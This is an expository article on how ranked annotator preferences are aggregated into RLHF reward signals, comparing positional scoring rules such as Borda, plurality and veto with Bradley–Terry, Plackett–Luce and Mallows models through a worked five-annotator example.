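# Positional scoring and probabilistic models for aggregating ranked human feedback

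## How annotator rankings become a training signal

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers ask people to compare a language model's responses, then train the model to give more of the responses that people prefer. People often disagree about which response is better, but the training algorithm requires a single score for each one, so their rankings have to be combined. Two families of methods do this. Positional scoring rules, which come from voting theory, give points for each place in a ranking and add them up. Probabilistic models, which come from statistics and psychology, treat rankings as the product of a random process and estimate the scores behind it.

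*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF in three steps. First, a language model learns to follow instructions. Second, people judge its responses, and a reward model learns to predict those judgments. Third, an algorithm adjusts the language model so that the reward model scores its responses higher. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Where a program can check an answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers also train on the result of the check. Human preferences matter most for style and other qualities that are hard to write as a test.

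### What annotators provide

An annotator is a person, or a model standing in for one, who compares or ranks responses. A slate is the set of responses to one prompt that an annotator sees together. The smallest slate has two responses, and its record consists of the prompt, the two responses and a label for the preferred one. Some interfaces also ask how much better the preferred response is. Anthropic's early work used eight levels, from strongly favoring one response to strongly favoring the other, but Lambert notes that the developers reduced each rating to a choice of one response over the other before training the reward model.

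Showing annotators more responses per prompt saves reading time because they only have to read the prompt once. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, therefore asked people to pick the best of four responses. They had found that people struggled to make fine and consistent distinctions when giving absolute scores. Picking the best of four settles three pairwise comparisons, between the winner and each of the other responses, but leaves the order of the other three unknown.

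A full ranking of K responses gives a preference for each of its K(K − 1)/2 pairs. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had annotators rank four to nine responses at a time, which produced 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. They used these pairs to train the reward model for InstructGPT, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass because pairs from the same ranking are strongly correlated. Keeping each ranking's pairs together in one training batch prevented the overfitting. The loss function still had a separate term for each pair, as if the pairs were independent observations, a practice known as rank-breaking.

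Full rankings are still used. In a 2025 study of what the public wants from its models, OpenAI had each participant rank four responses to a prompt. For a related dataset, it asked participants to rate six criteria from −10 to 10 after they finished a ranking, with numbers further from zero meaning that the participant cared more. Rankings carry more information than single pairs, but *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) lists several difficulties with them: ties, inconsistent rankings from models that act as judges, and majority preferences that form a cycle.

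### From a score to a change in behavior

A reward model is a trained function that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Ouyang and colleagues made theirs by removing the last layer of a language model and training the rest to output a score, using annotators' rankings of responses to about 33,000 prompts. The reward model then had to score responses no annotator had seen, because the language model it was used to train kept producing new ones.

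Reinforcement learning raises the probability of responses that score well. Without any restraint, the language model would drift toward strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the new model moves away from the old one. For each prompt, training maximizes

average reward − (1/β) × divergence from the old model.

The divergence here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence: the average, over the new model's responses, of the logarithm of new probability divided by old probability. The number β sets how hard training pushes toward reward. Write π₀(y) for the old probability of a response y, π(y) for the new one and r(y) for its reward. At the maximum, with probabilities that sum to one, the quantity r(y) − (1/β) log(π(y)/π₀(y)) must be the same for every response. Solving for π(y) gives

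π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(β · r(y)).

The new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times the exponential of β times its reward. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) use this form in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Ziegler and colleagues and Lambert multiply the penalty by β instead, so their β is the reciprocal of this one.

Training multiplies the odds of one response against another by exp(β × the gap between their rewards). Adding the same amount to every reward leaves these odds unchanged, but widening a gap can change them greatly. In their summarization experiments, Ziegler and colleagues scaled rewards to a standard deviation of 1 and used penalties that correspond to a β of 10 for news articles and about 33 for Reddit posts. At a β of 10, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 2.7, while a gap of 0.5 multiplies them by 148. Two methods of merging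 rankings can therefore both rank A above B but produce models that behave quite differently because the reward gaps differ.

Real training only approaches this formula. Ziegler and colleagues compared their trained model with the theoretical optimum on a task where they knew the reward exactly, and found a significant gap after two million samples. Longer training mostly closed the gap.

### Two families and where they come from

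A positional scoring rule assigns a fixed number of points to each place in a ranking and adds them up, without modeling why annotators rank as they do. The best-known rule, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century, spaces the points equally. His contemporary, the Marquis de Condorcet, preferred to compare candidates in pairs and see which one most voters favored. The two approaches can produce different winners, and voting theorists still argue over which should count for more.

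Probabilistic models begin with an assumption about how rankings arise. In the most common version, each response has a hidden quality, and an annotator usually prefers the response of higher quality. Fitting the model means finding the qualities that make the observed rankings most probable. *A continuous rating method for preferential voting* (2008) explains that Ernst Zermelo devised a method of this kind for match results in 1929. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952, and it is usually named after them for that reason, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023). In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce extended the idea from pairs to choices among many options. He assumed that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options does not depend on what other options are available, and the extended model gives a probability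 to every possible ranking. Mallows models instead start from one central ranking and make other rankings less likely the more they differ from it.

The statistical family reached modern machine learning with *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), in which Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of an agent's behavior, asked which was better, and fitted a reward function with the Bradley–Terry model. They compared the result to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. The 2019 and 2022 experiments at OpenAI applied the approach to language models. According to Lambert, most preference training still relies on Bradley–Terry reward models. The model is practical partly because it supplies a formula that a neural network can be trained to minimize directly.

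### Five annotators and three responses

Suppose a user asks for a joke about a politician. Response A is a biting joke, B is a mild one and C is a polite refusal. Three annotators enjoy sharp humor and prefer any joke to a refusal, so they rank the responses A, B, C. The other two like the mild joke but prefer a refusal to the biting one, so they rank them B, C, A. Together, all the annotators' rankings of a slate are called a profile.

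| Number of annotators | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |

A majority contest takes two responses, ignores the rest, and goes to the one that more annotators rank higher. Three responses give three contests.

| Contest | Votes for the first | Votes for the second | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 3 | 2 | A |
| A against C | 3 | 2 | A |
| B against C | 5 | 0 | B |

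A is the Condorcet winner here, meaning that it beats every other response in a head-to-head majority vote. But it wins both of its contests by a single vote, and two of the five annotators rank it last, while none rank B last. Majority rule therefore favors A, though wanting a response that everyone can accept is a reason to choose B. The Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* calls the choice of voting rule a value judgment because different rules can pick different winners from the same profile.

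Some profiles have no Condorcet winner. If one annotator ranks A, B, C, a second ranks B, C, A and a third ranks C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The majority preference is cyclic even though each annotator's ranking is consistent.

Real data rarely contain a profile as complete as the one with the jokes. Ziegler and colleagues sent only 5 percent of their queries to five different people, as a check on agreement. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) contrast RLHF with elections. Voting theorists usually assume that there is a fixed list of candidates and that each voter ranks all of them. In RLHF, an annotator sees a small sample of unlimited possible responses, and the reward model has to score the ones that nobody ranked. Dai and Fleisig distinguish the problem of merging people's judgments from that of extending them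 to new responses, and argue that RLHF research has dealt almost entirely with the second. A complete profile makes it possible to study merging by itself.

### Noise or real disagreement

The two annotators who put A last may have made a mistake, or they may just have different tastes. If the responses have a correct order that each annotator sees imperfectly, merging rankings is an estimation problem, and more annotators will bring the answer closer to the truth. Halpern and colleagues observe that this view is implicit in standard reward modeling, which treats annotators as interchangeable. If instead people differ about biting jokes and nobody has made an error, more annotators will measure the split more exactly without removing it, and merging the rankings means deciding whose preference the model should follow.

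The rate at which annotators agree does not show whether their disagreements come from mistakes or from different preferences. The annotators who ranked responses for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time. If one response is always better and each annotator independently identifies it 84 percent of the time, two annotators will agree in about 73 percent of cases. They will agree about as often if everyone has the same preference on 45 percent of the comparisons and the population splits evenly on the rest.

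Other evidence suggests that at least some of the disagreement is real. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reviews research that traces it to ambiguous text, subjective interpretation and differences in values. One of the datasets it covers, PRISM, has 1,500 participants from 75 countries, and their preferences about model behavior were subjective and depended on context. Ouyang and colleagues studied a narrower group, annotators from one team of about 40 contractors who had all done well on the same screening test. They divided the annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the group left out. Accuracy was 69.6 percent on the group left out, only slightly below the 72.4 percent on the groups used for training. Because the annotators were selected in the same way, this is limited evidence about a wider public. Ouyang and colleagues themselves wrote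 that their method aligned the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people" and not to human values in general.

A third possibility is that an annotator had no real preference and answered because the task required an answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point to sixty years of behavioral research in which people did this. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts, so the choice of annotators can matter as much as the choice of aggregation method. This does not prove that the removed answers were uninformative. Ghafouri and colleagues allow that people often form a preference on the spot, and that such answers, though unstable, carry some information.

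If a correct order exists, the best method of merging rankings is the one that recovers it most reliably. Otherwise, social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, usually judges methods by axioms, which are requirements that a method must meet on every profile. One axiom, unanimity, requires that if every annotator prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher score, so B must score above C in the example. Another requires that a Condorcet winner, if there is one, comes first, which would put A on top. Dai and Fleisig caution that axioms written for elections need rewording here, because a reward model must score every possible response, not just name a winner. Some axioms, such as the requirement that a vote never ends in a tie, have no clear counterpart.

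## Positional scoring: turning places into points

A positional scoring rule has a scoring vector, which lists the points it gives for first place, second place and so on. A lower place never earns more points than a higher one, and first place earns more than last.

Plurality gives 1 point for first place and 0 for the rest, so a response's score is the number of annotators who ranked it first. Veto gives 1 point for every place except the last, so the score is the number of annotators who didn't rank the response last. Borda's rule uses equal steps. With m responses, first place earns m − 1 points and each later place earns one point less, down to 0 for last place. Top-heavy rules make the step from first to second place larger than the later ones. Reciprocal rank, for example, gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

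These rules produce different winners when three annotators rank the jokes A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A.

| Rule | Points | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 1, 0, 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | A |
| Reciprocal rank | 1, 1/2, 1/3 | 3.67 | 3.5 | 2 | A |
| Borda | 2, 1, 0 | 6 | 7 | 2 | B |
| Veto | 1, 1, 0 | 3 | 5 | 2 | B |

Adding the same number to the points for every place, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the order of the totals unchanged. Any scoring vector for three places can therefore take the form (1, s, 0), where s lies between 0 and 1. The value of s is 0 for plurality, 1/4 for reciprocal rank, 1/2 for Borda and 1 for veto. A then scores 3, B scores 3s + 2 and C scores 2s. C always trails B. A wins when s is below 1/3, B wins when it is above 1/3, and the two tie at 1/3.

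Sensible-looking point systems fall on both sides of this threshold. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (Berker, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) lists three that Formula One has used. The top three places earned 10, 6 and 4 points from 1991 to 2002, then 10, 8 and 6 until 2009, then 25, 18 and 15 until 2018. Applied to the jokes, A and B tie at 38 points each under the first system, B wins by 44 to 42 under the second, and A wins by 105 to 104 under the third. Longer slates leave more room for such differences, because a vector for m places has m − 2 free numbers.

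### How spacing affects the trained model

The spacing of the points also matters in training. In this example, each response's reward is its average points per annotator, the starting model gives A, B and C equal probability, and β is 1. The formula from the previous section then gives these probabilities.

| Rule | Average points (A, B, C) | New probabilities (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | 1.2, 1.4, 0.4 | 0.37, 0.46, 0.17 |
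| Plurality | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.42, 0.35, 0.23 |

At this β the two rules produce fairly similar models. At a β of 10, in the range Ziegler and colleagues used, Borda points give B a probability of 88 percent, while plurality points give A 88 percent. The choice of points can therefore matter much more under strong training than under gentle training.

Multiplying all the points by a constant has the same effect as multiplying β by that constant. If Borda points are 1, 1/2, 0 instead of 2, 1, 0, a β of 1 gives probabilities of 0.36, 0.40 and 0.24, and a β of 2 gives the same probabilities as 2, 1, 0 at a β of 1. Comparing two scoring rules at a single β therefore mixes the effect of the relative spacing of their points with the effect of their overall scale.

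### Reinforcement and the Condorcet winner

If the rankings from two separate teams of annotators each elect the same response, the merged rankings should elect it too. Reinforcement requires that when two separate groups have winners in common, the merged group elect exactly those common winners. Scoring rules satisfy reinforcement because each response's total in the merged group is the sum of its totals in the two groups.

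In 1975 H. Peyton Young proved that a rule for electing winners that treats all annotators alike and all responses alike satisfies reinforcement and continuity if and only if it is a scoring rule, as Berker and colleagues recount. Continuity means that enough copies of one group will outweigh any fixed group that disagrees with it. A developer who wants reinforcement can therefore choose only the scoring vector and how to break ties.

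However, no scoring rule always elects the Condorcet winner, as the jokes show. Among the original five annotators, A is the Condorcet winner. Six more then join: two who rank A, C, B, two who rank C, B, A and two who rank B, A, C. Each response appears twice in each place among the six, so under the vector (1, s, 0) all three gain 2 + 2s points and the gap between A and B stays the same. But four of the six prefer B to A, which turns A's 3–2 win into a 6–5 win for B. B also beats C, by 7 to 4, so B is now the Condorcet winner.

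A rule with s below 1/3 elects A both before and after the newcomers arrive, and is wrong by Condorcet's standard the second time. A rule with s above 1/3 elects B both times and is wrong the first time. At exactly 1/3, A and B tie in both profiles.

The same argument applies to any rule that satisfies reinforcement and treats all annotators equally and all responses equally. Such a rule must declare a three-way tie when applied to the six newcomers alone, because their rankings favor no response over another. Reinforcement then requires the merged group to keep the original winner, while Condorcet's criterion requires the winner to change. Choosing between Borda and Condorcet therefore partly means deciding whether a perfectly balanced group of annotators should be able to affect the result.

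### Why pairwise results are enough for Borda

In a ranking of m responses, the one in place r gets m − r Borda points, one for each response below it. A response's total over all the rankings is therefore the number of votes it receives across its pairwise contests. A receives 3 votes against B and 3 against C, for a total of 6. B receives 2 and 5, for 7, and C receives 2 and 0, for 2. Dividing by the ten votes each could have received gives 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2, which are the responses' average shares of the vote in their pairwise contests.

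No other spacing has this property. Suppose one annotator ranks A, B, C and another ranks C, B, A. Every pairwise contest is tied, as it would be if the rankings were B, A, C and C, A, B. Under the vector (1, s, 0), A scores 1 in the first case and 2s in the second, so a rule that depends only on pairwise results must have s = 1/2. In a longer ranking, the same argument applies to any three neighboring places, so the middle one must be worth the average of the other two, which makes all the steps equal.

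Rank-breaking, which splits each ranking into pairwise comparisons, keeps everything Borda's rule needs from complete rankings but loses the count of first places that plurality needs. Because Borda's rule needs only pairwise comparisons, it is closely related to the Bradley–Terry model, which is also fitted to them.

### Ties, partial rankings and slates of different lengths

When an annotator ranks two responses as equal, each usually gets the average of the points for the places they share. Under Borda's rule with three responses, two responses tied for first place get 1.5 points each. Halpern and colleagues count a tie as half a win in the pairwise definition, which gives the same totals.

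Partial rankings can be handled as large ties. Ziegler and colleagues asked people only for the best of four responses, so the other three tie, and each gets the average of the points for second, third and fourth place. Borda's rule then gives 3 points to the winner and 1 to each of the others. Plurality gives 1 and 0, and veto gives 1 and 2/3. Each rule gives the winner a fixed lead over three equal responses, so all scoring rules produce the same order from data of this kind. The spacing of points between places can change the order only when annotators rank more than their first choice.

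Borda points are hard to compare across slates of different lengths, such as InstructGPT's slates of four to nine responses. First place in a slate of four earns 3 points, and so does sixth place in a slate of nine. *Synthesizing Behaviorally-Grounded Reasoning Chains* (2025), which uses Borda points to compare finance models, therefore recommends averaging raw points only when the set of candidates is fixed.

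Dividing a response's points by m − 1 gives the share of the other responses in the slate that it beats. Halpern and colleagues define a response's Borda score as the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a random response from the pool. If every slate is a random sample from that pool, the share of wins estimates this probability whatever the slate's length. Plurality has no such simple correction for slate length. A response that an annotator prefers to 80 percent of the pool comes first in 51 percent of slates of four but only 17 percent of slates of nine. If slates are not random and some responses face stronger competition than others, even the share of wins is misleading.

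### Rank-derived points as training rewards

Several training methods from 2025 and 2026 use points of this kind as rewards, usually with a model doing the ranking. Most build on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the language model writes a group of responses to each prompt and each response gets a reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that response.

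The main reason for replacing raw scores with ranks is that the order of responses is often more reliable than the size of the gaps between their scores. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) points out that reward models learn from comparisons, so they predict which response is better more reliably than how much better it is. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that as a model improves, a judge's scores for its responses bunch together, for example between 0.8 and 0.9. The noise in the scores was then about as large as the differences between responses, and dividing by a small standard deviation magnified the noise.

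Equal steps between places are the most common choice. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) has a judge model rank the whole group and assigns rewards from 1 for the best response to −1 for the worst. *From Absolute to Relative* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses rewards from 1 to 0 for writing tasks. Zhang and colleagues use the same range for tasks such as travel planning, but get the ranking from a knockout tournament because comparing every pair would take too many comparisons. They order responses eliminated in the same round by their average scores in earlier matches.

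Equally spaced scores from 1 to 0 and from 1 to −1 give the same advantages once GRPO has divided by the standard deviation. With eight responses, both run from about 1.5 to −1.5. Choi and colleagues skip the division and set the advantages directly, from 2 to −2, to match two standard deviations of a standardized variable. This range is about 30 percent wider than GRPO's for eight responses. They calculate that, with eight responses, the random part of each update has an expected squared size 1.71 times that of GRPO.

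Their method did better than GRPO overall. With an 8-billion-parameter model, GPT-5 preferred its summaries to GRPO's in 52 to 61 percent of comparisons, depending on the training step and sampling temperature. For chat, the range was 46 to 59 percent. The method also reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps. Some of that speed may come from the wider range of points rather than the use of ranks. The wider range also gives the reward more weight relative to the divergence penalty.

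Niu and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because they converted the scores of existing reward models to ranks. This raised the result on a writing benchmark from 72.9 to 73.6 with one reward model and from 73.1 to 74.7 with another. A new model trained to rank several responses at once reached 81.3, so the quality of the ranking mattered far more than the conversion. These averages can also hide a drawback of ranks. A group of nearly identical responses gets the same spread of rewards as a group with one excellent response and one terrible one. If the judge orders the nearly identical responses at random, training gives that noise as much weight as a real difference in quality.

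In all these methods, one judge ranks each slate, so any strictly decreasing points reproduce that judge's order. The spacing still affects what the model learns, because training averages over many prompts. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) compares the prompts to voters and the model's strategies to candidates. Suppose A, B and C are three styles of answer that earn 1, s and 0 points for first, second and third place, and the model cannot tell which prompts suit which style. If three prompts in five produce the ranking A, B, C and the other two produce B, C, A, each style's average reward is its positional score. Training will then favor style A if s is below 1/3 and style B if s is above 1/3.

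#### Comparing with reference responses

Another approach is to reward a response for the number of others it beats. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, have a judge model compare responses in pairs and multiply each response's wins by a constant. If the judge is consistent, these scores are Borda points. A version that needs fewer comparisons compares each response only with a small set of reference responses, called anchors, from a fixed model.

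With an 8-billion-parameter judge, the anchor version raised the trained model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, to 39.4 percent, compared with 35.8 percent when the reward was the judge's probability of preferring a response. Asking the judge eight times about each pair and taking the majority answer raised the score to 41.3 percent. More anchors helped at first, but performance leveled off or fell slightly with as many as 256.

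Wang and colleagues want reward gaps to be proportional to gaps in quality. Counting wins achieves this less fully than they argue. When the sampled responses compete with each other and the judge is consistent, neighbors in the ranking always differ by one win, however far apart they are in quality. Scoring against anchors works better, because two responses of very different quality will usually have more anchors between them, but the reward gap then depends on where the anchors lie.

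In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) define a response's reward as the share of the old model's responses to the same prompt that score no higher than it does. They estimate this share from a sample of the old model's responses. If exact ties are negligible, the rewards of the old model's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, however the original scores were distributed.

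This makes the formula for the trained model unusually simple. The new probabilities must sum to one, which normally requires an average over every possible response. Here, in the notation of the previous section, that average is just the integral of exp(βq) for q from 0 to 1, which is (exp(β) − 1)/β. The new probability of a response with reward q is therefore

π(y) = π₀(y) · β exp(βq) / (exp(β) − 1).

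At a β of 10, the best response becomes about 10 times as likely as before, and the median response falls to about 7 percent of its old probability. No response can gain more than the best one does here, however high its raw score. Further transformations can change how strongly the points favor the top places while keeping the formula exact. On LeetCode programming problems, the method passed an average of 32.7 percent of tests, compared with 30.2 percent for direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains on pairs of responses.

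#### Top-heavy rewards

Top-heavy points make sense when users mostly see the first result. *MM-R5* (2025) trains a model to sort documents by relevance, with a reward based on 1/rank³ for each relevant document. *Eliminating Out-of-Domain Recommendations in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (2025) uses 1/log₂(rank + 1), where rank is the position of the item the user wanted. For three places, these correspond to an s of about 0.09 and 0.26, so both would elect A in the joke example. In both papers, though, the model being trained produces the ranking, and the points measure how good that ranking is.

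The "Borda reward" in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) can behave quite differently from Borda's rule, despite its name. It gives a model points only for items that it puts in exactly the right place, with more points for places near the top. If the right order is A, B, C, a model that answers B, C, A gets nothing, even though it correctly ranks B above C.

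For mathematics and logic problems, Niu and colleagues add a small bonus for rank to the reward for a correct answer. Their motive is that a group of answers that are all right or all wrong gives GRPO nothing to learn from. In one of their training runs, fewer than 40 percent of prompts still produced a mixed group in the later stages. The bonus is

0.1 × tanh(number of places / rank − 1),

where tanh is a function that levels off at 1. They intend it to boost the top responses, but in a group of eight it hardly separates them. Before the multiplication by 0.1, the bonuses are 1.000, 0.995, 0.931, 0.762, 0.537, 0.322, 0.142 and 0, with the largest steps in the middle of the ranking. The bonus is too small for a wrong answer to overtake a right one. A right answer near the bottom of a good group could still get a negative advantage, so they limit that penalty to 0.001.

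### Choosing the points by consistency

Most of these point systems are based on convention or a rough idea of which places matter. Berker and colleagues propose using the rankings themselves to choose a rule. Their method, aggregation by consistency, starts with a list of acceptable rules and works as follows.

1. Assign each annotator at random to one of two groups.
2. Apply every rule on the list to each group separately.
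3. For each rule, count the pairs of responses that its two outputs order differently. A pair that is tied in either output counts as half.
4. Repeat with new random splits, and choose the rule with the lowest average count.

The method is based on the idea that a good rule should give about the same answer if someone collected the data again. In one example, equal numbers of annotators rank A, B, C, then A, C, B, then B, C, A. Plurality gives a clear order, because A has twice as many first places as B and C has none. Under veto, all three responses are tied, since each comes last equally often. If the data is split in half, any response with more than its share of last places in one half must have less than its share in the other, so the halves tend to give opposite orders under veto, and the method chooses plurality.

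Consistency cannot settle the argument about the jokes. Over all 32 ways of dividing the five annotators, plurality and veto both average 1.06 disagreements and Borda averages 1.13. The two most consistent of these rules therefore produce different winners, since plurality elects A and veto elects B. More annotators would make the averages more informative, but a rule can be perfectly reproducible and still give a minority's last choice the top score. Consistency is a good reason to prefer one rule to another when annotators differ mostly because of noise, and a weaker reason when they differ in taste.

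#### Axioms and computation

Berker and colleagues also adapt the axiomatic approach to methods that choose among rules. Reversal symmetry requires that reversing every ranking also reverses the chosen scoring vector, so plurality becomes veto and Borda stays the same. Plurality-shuffling consistency applies to profiles where every order of the responses below first place appears equally often, so only first places carry information. Given enough copies of such a profile, the method should choose plurality. Aggregation by consistency satisfies both axioms. Any method that chooses the rule whose output maximizes annotators' total utility violates plurality-shuffling consistency, under any definition of utility.

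A third axiom, union consistency, applies reinforcement to rules: if the same rule is best for two groups of annotators, it should be best for the merged group. Every method that treats annotators alike and satisfies the other two axioms must fail this one, including aggregation by consistency. A more practical weakness is that moving a response up in some annotators' rankings can change which rule the method chooses, and the new rule may place that response lower. Experiments suggest that this is rare. If every rule on the list elects the Condorcet winner when there is one, the method will too, and the same holds for respecting unanimity.

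Searching over all scoring vectors is hard in the worst case. Even for a single split into equal halves, deciding whether any scoring vector makes the two halves agree completely is NP-complete, so no efficient algorithm works in all cases unless P = NP. Approximating the smallest possible disagreement to within any constant factor is just as hard, because the approximation would have to be zero exactly when the smallest disagreement is zero. Choosing from a short list of ordinary rules is easy, since one can test each rule. For the full set, Berker and colleagues use a randomized search and usually average over ten splits. Each of their experiments took between half an hour and three hours on a laptop.

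#### Results on artificial and real rankings

The first experiments used artificial rankings with a known correct order, generated from two of the statistical models in the next section, Mallows and Plackett–Luce. Each of 100 annotators ranked 10 of 100 items. For both models, the rule with the least disagreement between halves also came closest to the correct order, and it was the theoretically recommended rule for that model. The method identified this rule without using any information about how the rankings were generated.

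The real data came from peer review, elections and sport, and RLHF was only a motivation. Astronomers who apply for time on the ALMA radio telescope each rank ten of the other proposals. On two rounds of more than 1,600 proposals each, Borda's rule did about as well as the best scoring vector the search found, and both were much more consistent than plurality or veto. Removing each proposal's best and worst rank before applying Borda, which the observatory's staff had considered, made the results less consistent.

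In Formula One, where each race is treated as an annotator ranking the drivers, the more recent point systems were more consistent than Borda's equal steps, and an optimized vector was slightly better than those. The best spacing therefore depends on where in the rankings the reliable information lies. Results from 25 American city elections also suggest that the best rule varies. In 21 of them, at least one rule gave identical results on both halves in every split, but it was not always the same rule.

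## Probabilistic models of rankings

A probabilistic model's inferences from rankings depend on the kind of error it assumes annotators can make. Even the top-ranked joke differs between models.

### Comparing two responses

In a random utility model, each response i has a reward r_i, and an annotator's impression of it is r_i plus random noise that differs for each annotator and response. The annotator prefers the response with the higher total.

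In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a version with normally distributed noise. The chance that i beats j is then Φ(r_i − r_j), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and rewards are measured in standard deviations of the difference between two noise terms.

The Bradley–Terry model follows from Gumbel noise instead. The Gumbel distribution is a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side, and its density is exp(−x − e^(−x)). The difference between two independent Gumbel draws follows the logistic curve, so

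P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j))) = w_i / (w_i + w_j), where w_i = exp(r_i).

The weight of response i is w_i. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73 percent chance of being preferred, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88 percent chance. The normal and logistic curves have nearly the same shape, so the choice between them makes little difference for single pairs.

### Ranking as repeated choice

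With three or more responses, Gumbel noise leads to the Plackett–Luce model. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, describe an equivalent process that makes the link easy to see. Give each response an alarm that rings at a random time, with a constant rate equal to its weight, and rank the responses in the order their alarms ring. (If u is an annotator's impression of a response, exp(−u) has exactly the distribution of such a ringing time.)

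The chance that a given alarm rings first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. An alarm with a constant rate has no memory, so after the first one rings, the others carry on as if they had just started. The same rule therefore fills second place from the remaining responses, then third place, and so on. For three responses,

P(A, B, C) = w_A / (w_A + w_B + w_C) × w_B / (w_B + w_C).

Under Luce's independence assumption, the odds of choosing one response over another do not depend on which other responses are available. With only two responses, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

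### Fitting the models

The fitted rewards maximize the likelihood, which is the probability they give to all the data. Its logarithm is easier to work with. For Bradley–Terry it is

sum over comparisons of log σ(r_winner − r_loser),

where σ is the logistic curve. For Plackett–Luce, let r₁, r₂, …, r_m be the rewards of the responses in first place, second place and so on. The log-likelihood is

sum over rankings, and over places t from 1 to m − 1, of r_t − log(exp(r_t) + … + exp(r_m)).

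Both functions are concave, so any local maximum is also a global maximum. At the maximum of the Bradley–Terry likelihood, each response's expected number of wins equals its actual number. A standard algorithm repeatedly replaces each weight w_i with the response's number of wins divided by the sum of 1/(w_i + w_j) over its comparisons. A neural reward model has no separate weight for each response, so developers adjust its parameters by gradient descent on the negative of the same function.

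The calculation is fast for a fixed list of items. Turner, van Etten and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling rankings in R*, fitted a Plackett–Luce model to 5,000 rankings of ten kinds of sushi in 1.4 seconds. They also explain that, without ties, the best-fitting rewards are finite only if a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. The jokes meet this condition because A beats B in some rankings, B beats C in all of them and C beats A in two. If only the three annotators who put A first had taken part, A would never lose. Raising its reward would then always raise the likelihood, so no finite reward for A would fit best.

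In the 2002 NASCAR season, four drivers finished last in every race they entered, so their fitted log weights would be minus infinity. Turner and colleagues solve this by adding an imaginary competitor that wins and loses against every real one, with each imaginary comparison usually given half the weight of a real one. The problem is common in RLHF, where a slate often has only one ranking, so no chain of wins leads from the bottom response to the top one. A neural reward model shares its parameters across prompts, which links the slates, and developers can also stop training early or penalize large rewards.

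### Three fits to the jokes

In the five rankings, B wins seven of its ten comparisons, A wins six and C wins two. Only differences in reward matter, so the table sets A's reward to 0.

| Model | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, all pairs | 0 | 0.31 | −1.24 |
| Thurstone, all pairs | 0 | 0.22 | −0.75 |
| Plackett–Luce, whole rankings | 0 | 0.49 | −0.80 |

All three put B first. The Plackett–Luce weights, scaled to sum to one, are 0.53 for B, 0.32 for A and 0.15 for C. With a β of 10 and equal starting probabilities, training on the Bradley–Terry rewards makes B about 21 times as likely as A, while training on the Plackett–Luce rewards makes it about 136 times as likely, because they put a larger gap between A and B.

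None of these models fits the votes well.

| Contest | Actual share | Bradley–Terry | Plackett–Luce |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% | 38% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% | 69% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% | 78% |

Bradley–Terry's predicted win probabilities are off by about 18 percentage points for every pair, and it predicts the wrong winner between A and B. The fitted Plackett–Luce model assigns its highest probability, 37 percent, to the ranking B, A, C, which no annotator gave.

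### Mallows models and Kemeny's rule

A Mallows model uses a central ranking instead of rewards. It gives every ranking a probability proportional to φ^d, where φ is between 0 and 1 and d is the distance from the central ranking. In the most common version, d is the number of pairs of items that the two rankings order differently. When φ is near 0, annotators nearly always report the central ranking, and when φ is near 1, all rankings are almost equally likely.

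To fit the model, one has to choose the center and φ. If D is the total distance from the center to all n annotators' rankings, the log-likelihood is

D log φ − n log Z,

where Z is the sum of φ^d over all possible rankings. Z is the same for every center, and log φ is negative, so the best center always has the smallest D. Choosing the ranking with the fewest disagreements is Kemeny's rule, after the mathematician John Kemeny.

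For the jokes, the order A, B, C has no disagreements with three annotators and two with each of the other two, for a total of 4. The order B, A, C has one disagreement with every annotator, for a total of 5. B, C, A has a total of 6, and the remaining orders have at least 9. A therefore ranks first under the Mallows model, with φ at about 0.43.

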